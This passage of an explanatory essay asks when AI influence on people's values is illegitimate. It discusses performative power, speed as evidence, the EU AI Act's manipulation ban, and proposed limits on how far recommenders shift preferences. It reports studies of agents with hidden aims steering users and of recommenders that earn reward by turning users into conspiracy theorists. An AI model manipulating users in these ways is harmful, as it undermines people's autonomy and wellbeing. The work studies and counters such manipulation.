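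Nora Ammann proposes a different test in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She argues that a change in values is illegitimate if the person could not direct and correct it, or if something seriously impaired their ability to do so. Speed matters more under this test than in the other accounts, because a person who changes quickly has less time to notice and turn back. But slow change can also remove the chance to turn back. Someone who drifted into a strict religious group over ten years may find it harder to leave than someone who joined on impulse the day before, because they may no longer have friends outside it.

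In Ammann's own example, the change is slow. Suppose an AI assistant is graded on how well it anticipates what its user wants to eat. It could learn the user's varied tastes, or it could gradually narrow them until he always asks for a burger and fries. Each suggestion would have little effect, and the narrowing could happen without any malice. The user would end up satisfied every evening, but he would have lost a varied appetite that he might have wanted to keep.

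To describe how much a company can do of this kind, Ammann uses a measure called *performative power*, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study competition between digital platforms. It measures how far a firm that runs an algorithm can change the people who use it. In a simplified version:

performative power = the largest average change in users that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm

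For example, suppose a video platform has three possible rankings, which would raise the average user's political viewing by 1, 4 or 10 minutes a day. Its performative power over this habit is 10 minutes, even if it uses the first ranking and viewing rises by only 1 minute. A firm with a lot of this power can make people do what it predicted, which is often more profitable than prediction alone, the only option for a firm with little power.

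Performative power differs from a speed limit because it measures what a firm could do, while the historical pace of change shows only what happened. A platform with enormous power might leave its users' values alone this year. Observers who watched only the pace of change would see nothing unusual and would not learn what the platform could do next year.

Ammann treats value change driven by this power as illegitimate, because the people who change have no active part in it and the platform's design makes it harder for them to correct course. Applying this to every kind of steering would go too far. A weather service has great power over what people do in a hurricane, but people who act on its warnings are using their judgment. In Ammann's own terms, legitimacy depends on whether people can evaluate the influence and resist it, and the measure doesn't record that.

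A researcher who had worked on the recommender study by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also objected, in a comment on Ammann's essay, that performative power covers a single step, while values change over many. The researcher argued that the concept focuses attention on greedy firms, although a well-meaning developer who specifies a system's goal slightly wrong could cause the same harm. The researcher added that most recommenders at the time were designed to find the next item a user would click on, which can make people less predictable, as clickbait sometimes does. Ammann agreed that the pressure toward predictability comes from the technology combined with the commercial reasons for using it.

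### Fast and slow, legitimate and manipulative

Speed is not a good sign of manipulation, because it is easy to find legitimate changes that were fast and manipulative ones that were slow.

| | Probably legitimate | Probably manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | American support for same-sex marriage, 1988–2016 | AI agents with a hidden aim steering people's choices in one conversation |
| **Slow** | Early changes in Americans' views of wives' paid work | Cigarette advertising that linked smoking with vitality |

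Support for same-sex marriage rose unusually fast, probably in part because more gay people came out to friends and relatives. Campaigners on both sides no doubt also used misleading messages. But on any of the accounts above, someone who reconsiders after learning that a friend is gay has changed their mind legitimately, and this can happen within hours.

The experiment by Sabour and colleagues shows that manipulation can be fast. A single conversation with an agent that had a hidden aim moved many more people toward a harmful option than one with a neutral agent did. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports similar evidence from Shen and colleagues, who found that agents with hidden incentives could measurably change people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. The paper builds on this by using how much beliefs shift to test whether a warning display protects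 users.

That measure makes sense in a laboratory, where the researchers gave the agent its hidden aim. Outside the laboratory, the same shift could come from good advice. These experiments measured beliefs and choices rather than values, so they show that manipulation can be fast but not that it can change values as quickly.

In Fernández's model, American women learned from one another's experience whether a job would harm their families. If the model is right, they learned in the same reasonable way throughout, and change was slow in the early decades and faster later because there was more experience to learn from. An observer who took the faster pace as a sign of manipulation would have been wrong, because it came from better evidence.

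The Marlboro man appeared in cigarette advertisements for decades. According to Noggle's survey, critics of advertising cite him as an example of a misleading association, because he linked vitality to a product that causes lung cancer. This is the most disputable of the four cases. The philosopher Robert Arrington argued that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips argued that its critics greatly overestimate its power. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could add that viewers knew the cowboy wasn't giving medical advice. A critic could reply that viewers saw the advertisement but didn't notice the association forming. None of these arguments depends on how many years it took for smoking to seem manly.

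### When speed is evidence

Something can be evidence of manipulation without being part of its definition. How much a fast change should raise our suspicion depends on a ratio:

odds of manipulation after seeing a fast change = odds before × (share of manipulated changes that are fast ÷ share of ordinary changes that are fast)

Suppose that manipulation caused 10 of 100 changes in people's views, and ordinary causes the other 90. If 40 percent of the manipulated changes and 10 percent of the ordinary ones are fast, 4 fast changes are due to manipulation and 9 to ordinary causes. A fast change then has a 4 in 13 chance (31 percent) of being due to manipulation, up from 10 percent for changes overall. That is a good reason to look closer, though an ordinary cause is still more likely. If 10 percent of both kinds are fast, speed is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 10 percent.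 If manipulators mostly work slowly, so that only 5 percent of manipulated changes are fast compared with 10 percent of ordinary ones, a fast change lowers the chance to about 5 percent.

Nobody appears to have measured these shares for changes in values, so we don't know which version is closest to the truth. Wars, court rulings and new evidence have changed opinion quickly, which pushes the ratio down. Persuasive chatbots could push it up if they become a common means of manipulation, because they can reach many people at once. Monitoring could also change the ratio. If regulators looked only for fast changes, manipulators would have a reason to go slowly.

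Even covertness, which many definitions of manipulation include, can be a misleading sign of it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but warns that relying on covertness as a sign sometimes backfires. Speed is less closely connected to manipulation than covertness is, so it deserves less weight.

Evidence about how the change happened is more useful than its speed. Investigators could check whether the system earned more reward when its users changed, or whether the effect disappears when users learn what the system is trying to do. Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people what they want before the influence begins, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterward whether they approve of how they changed.

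Both questions have weaknesses. People who have changed may approve because of the change, as Alice does after her assistant soothes away her worries about food. Their earlier wishes aren't decisive either, since people sometimes learn that those wishes were mistaken. People also tend to say yes when researchers ask whether a system influenced them. Still, if users who wanted to spend less time on a platform end up spending more, and regret it once they learn how the platform kept them there, that is much stronger evidence of manipulation than fast change alone.

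### What European law prohibits

The European Union has made some manipulation by AI illegal. The ban is in Article 5 of its AI Act and took effect on February 2, 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

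1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The resulting behavior causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

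There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behavior and the harm. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines, citing a 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, say that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. But the ban doesn't apply if the manipulative behavior is merely incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The law also covers more than hidden influence, since Recital 29, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. Ordinary advertising that complies with the law doesn't in itself count as harmful manipulation.

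The ban remains in force after this year's revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The revision also added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

None of the four conditions mentions speed, and time matters only in judging harm. Recital 29 includes harms that build up over time, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists cumulative effects, duration and reversibility among the factors that help determine whether a harm is significant. The ban can therefore apply to an AI companion that isolates a lonely user over several years, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that changed a million people's minds in a week with accurate information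 and honest arguments.

The ban is harder to apply to changes in values than to bad purchases. According to the guidelines, subliminal techniques can affect how people form values and opinions, a criterion that the Future of Privacy Forum considers highly subjective and hard to apply. But the ban applies only if the change in values leads to a decision that is likely to cause significant physical, psychological or financial harm. If an AI companion used manipulative techniques to make its users less religious, and they stopped going to church but were otherwise no worse off, the ban would probably not apply, however fast the change happened.

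## Can a limit on preference change be built into an AI system?

Regulators can usually enforce a ban on manipulation only after people have started using a system. A developer could act earlier by training the system to limit how far it changes its users' preferences. Researchers have proposed rules for this and tested one kind on simulated users.

### When the system can change the person who judges it

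Developers often describe an AI system's task as a *Markov decision process*. In this model, the system repeatedly observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a reward. A fixed reward function determines how much each outcome is worth.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that the reward function is fixed. They add a second state, θ, for the person's state of mind, which includes anything that affects how she judges the system, such as her tastes, beliefs and moods. Each action can change both the world and θ, so the same action may be worth 10 to her today and −100 next month.

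One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if the system stops. He values the two actions as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Recommender systems trained for long-run engagement add up rewards as the person judges them at each moment. Suppose a system can either leave a user, Bob, alone for three steps or show him conspiracy theories at each step. Leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because he dislikes the first step, but it changes his preferences and he likes the next two. The system scores higher by changing him, although the original Bob would have valued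 those three steps at −300.

Over two steps, changing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so a system that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to change him. But short-term planning encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but makes readers distrust later recommendations, and only a system that plans further ahead would take that distrust into account.

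### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

None of the eight goals that Carroll and colleagues compare avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| The person at the end | Any influence is allowed if it leaves her satisfied |
| The person at the start | Her early views get locked in |
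| The person as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her improve on that course, and may still push her off it |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often the only option left is to do nothing |
| The person now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| One "correct" version of the person | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
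| Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often the only option left is to do nothing |

Serving a person's original preferences can also go wrong in a less obvious way. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would be unhappy throughout.

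Bob's numbers also describe a very different case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has more energy she will want to be nudged, even at times when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the rewards has to treat them alike.

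A fuller description might tell the cases apart, for instance by recording that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the problem partly comes from leaving out such information, but they doubt that developers could collect everything relevant.

### A cap and a budget

Kanwal and Tran take another approach, which is to limit the amount of influence. Their "bounded influence" rule is one of five constraints on a system that otherwise tries to improve people's well-being. Another, for example, is that it shouldn't make people's factual errors worse. The rule starts from a gap:

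Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

Here π is the way the system acts, and π₀ is a baseline, such as a system that intervenes as little as possible. E[θₜ] is the person's expected preferences at time *t*, averaged over the different ways things could turn out, and *d* is a measure of distance. The system must then meet two conditions:

- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every step (the cap)
- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B* (the budget)

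Suppose a woman talks with an assistant about her marriage once a month. Without the assistant, her acceptance of divorce would stay at 50 on a 100-point scale. The cap is 4 points and the budget is 12 (all these numbers are invented). One assistant moves her score by 1 point every month, while another moves it by 3 points in the first month and has no effect after that.

| Month | Gradual assistant: gap | Total so far | Sudden assistant: gap | Total so far |
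|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 (over the cap) | 15 (over budget) | 3 | 15 (over budget) |

Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change. As written, though, it limits how far she is from the baseline, not how far she moves from one step to the next. An assistant could move her 4 points in a single month, or even swing her from 46 to 54, without breaking the cap. An assistant that moved her by only a tenth of a point a month would break it after about three and a half years. A real speed limit would apply to the change in the gap:

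|*g*ₜ − *g*ₜ₋₁| ≤ δ_max

where *g* is the gap with a plus or minus sign to show its direction.

The rule also averages before it measures distance, so opposite effects can cancel out. If an assistant is equally likely to make someone 20 points more religious or 20 points less, her expected preferences don't change, so the measured distance is zero. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would fix this.

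The budget has the opposite problem, because it keeps counting a change that is already over. The sudden assistant exceeds the budget in the fifth month, four months after it last influenced her. Even an assistant that only corrected a mistaken belief about divorce law, and so moved her by one lasting point, would exceed the budget in the thirteenth month unless it moved her back.

### Compared with what?

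Researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested several baselines in small simulated worlds. In one world, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty for it at every step. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

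Using the starting state as the baseline causes a different problem. In another of these worlds, the belt carries sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent takes the dish away because the change would be irreversible if the person ate it. An assistant that had to keep its user close to her original preferences might likewise stop her from changing her own mind.

A third option is to compare each step with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step alone. The agent is then penalized for each effect only once and has no reason to undo it. But a simple version misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next check, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore project what would happen with and without the action into the future before comparing the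 two. For an assistant that introduces a lonely man to an extreme religious group, this would mean forecasting his views years ahead.

The right baseline also depends on the system's purpose. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one, since a tutor that changed nothing would be useless. They add that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences reflect an addiction or discrimination.

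### Could history supply the numbers?

Kanwal and Tran leave the cap, the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline open. Past rates of value change are not a good source for the cap and the budget, because they measure the total change from all causes, whereas the gap is only the part that one system adds. The closest historical match to the gap is the estimated effect of a single medium, such as the share of Brazil's fertility decline attributed to Globo.

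Even if regulators chose a historical pace, they would have to decide how to turn it into a budget. Suppose they let a system add 0.24 points a year, the median pace of change in American attitudes, for ten years. The final gap is 2.4 points. Adding up the gaps once a year gives a total of 13.2, but adding them up once a month gives 145.2, so the same influence would use up eleven times as much of the budget because someone measured the gap more often.

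The rate at which a population's values change is also a poor limit for an individual. The average would change by 0.24 points a year if about one person in 400 switched from complete rejection to complete acceptance each year and everybody else stayed the same. A cap of 0.24 points per person would rule out that kind of ordinary change of mind. It would be better to base an individual limit on panel surveys that show how far people's answers usually move without AI, though researchers would first have to separate lasting changes from passing ones.

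Limiting only the population average would allow too much. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, show why with a model in which each user's next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her current opinion and the latest recommendation:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = α*x*₀ + β*x*ₖ + (1 − α − β)*u*ₖ

Suppose a system gives each user one random recommendation and repeats it indefinitely, and the recommendations have the same distribution as the users' original opinions. If people give no lasting weight to their original opinion (α = 0), they end up agreeing with their recommendation. The population's opinions are as spread out as before, so a survey would show no change. But if opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical user has moved about 28 points.

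That is an extreme case. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, values that Lanzetti and colleagues use in a simulation, users keep a third of their original opinion and move about 19 points, and the standard deviation shrinks from 20 to 15. A careful survey could detect the narrower spread, but the average would not change.

A limit on each system may also fail when people use several. If five assistants each moved a man 3 points in the same direction and the effects added up, he would end up 15 points from where he would have been without them, though each had stayed under a cap of 4. The limit can also fail if two assistants give him the same advice and either alone would have moved him 10 points. Removing only one would still leave him 10 points away, so each would count as having no effect if the baseline includes the other. A shared limit on their combined effect would solve this only if rival companies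 pooled their data and agreed on how much of the limit each could use.

The most basic difficulty is that a system can only infer preferences from what people say and do. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods mix lasting preferences with passing states. For example, someone who has just eaten breakfast may seem to have lost her taste for food. Asking people more often does not fully solve this, because how a question is asked can shape the preference.

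Errors of this kind matter less for groups. If random error throws each person's estimate off by about 5 points, a 4-point cap is hard to enforce for any one user, but the average across 10,000 users would be off by only about 0.05 points. For now, limits on groups are therefore more practical than limits on individuals, even though it is individuals who need protection.

### Penalizing predicted shifts

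In 2022, Carroll and colleagues developed a way to estimate, before a recommender system is launched, how it would shift users' preferences. They train a neural network to estimate each user's current preferences from records of what people saw and what they chose. An assumed rule about how people choose converts that estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong. Developers can then use the network to simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender.

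To discourage large shifts, they train the recommender to maximize a sum of three values:

value by current preferences + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by preferences under random recommendations

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the last two values count. In the tests, all three values counted equally. If a recommender makes people love videos their earlier selves would have hated, it gains on the first value but loses on the second. The table compares two recommenders that plan ahead, one trained only on the first value and one trained on the sum of all three.

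| Value of the recommendations, judged by | Engagement only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Engagement fell by 30 percent, a loss that a company competing for attention may not want to accept. The higher sum is partly to be expected, because the training maximized it, but the simulated users' preferences also stayed closer to where they started.

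These recommenders learned from the "true" simulated users, which real developers wouldn't have. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained one on users predicted from past records, the sum was almost as high, at 15.52. The predictions overestimated the score of the recommender without a penalty, giving 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, but they still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

These results come from a simulation designed to reward manipulation, and the method needs a good assumption about how people choose. It also penalizes influence without capping it, so a large enough gain in engagement can still outweigh the penalty for a big shift. The penalty is based on how much a person's earlier self would have valued the recommendations, not on how far her preferences moved. If she came to share a sponsor's politics through videos she would always have enjoyed, the penalty could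 be close to zero.

### What monitoring would need

Predictions can be wrong, so developers and researchers would also have to check what happens to real users. They can measure a baseline by withholding the system from a random group, but only for averages, because nobody can observe how a particular user would have developed without it.

Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. For a 2-point difference, they would need about 9,800. Asking everyone the same question before the trial would reduce these numbers to about 56,000 and 3,500, if the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8.

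People without the system may switch to a rival product or pick up new views from friends who have it. Introducing a feature town by town would reduce the influence of friends, much as the slow spread of television did by accident. People could still switch to a rival product, so researchers would also have to record which other AI systems people use.

Long panel surveys would detect individual shifts like those in the model by Lanzetti and colleagues. Interviews should begin before people start using a system and continue for a year or two after some of them stop.

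Researchers also need usage data, because few people can accurately recall how often they talked with a chatbot last year or what they discussed. European law may soon make such data easier to get. On August 31, 2026, the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the added duties, which include giving vetted researchers access to data for qualifying research on systemic risks.

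The designation may leave out the conversations that matter most for values. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU but accounts for only part of the chatbot's use. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave her husband may never trigger a search. Even complete records would show only what she discussed and for how long, not what she values. To study that, researchers would need her permission to link the records to her survey answers.
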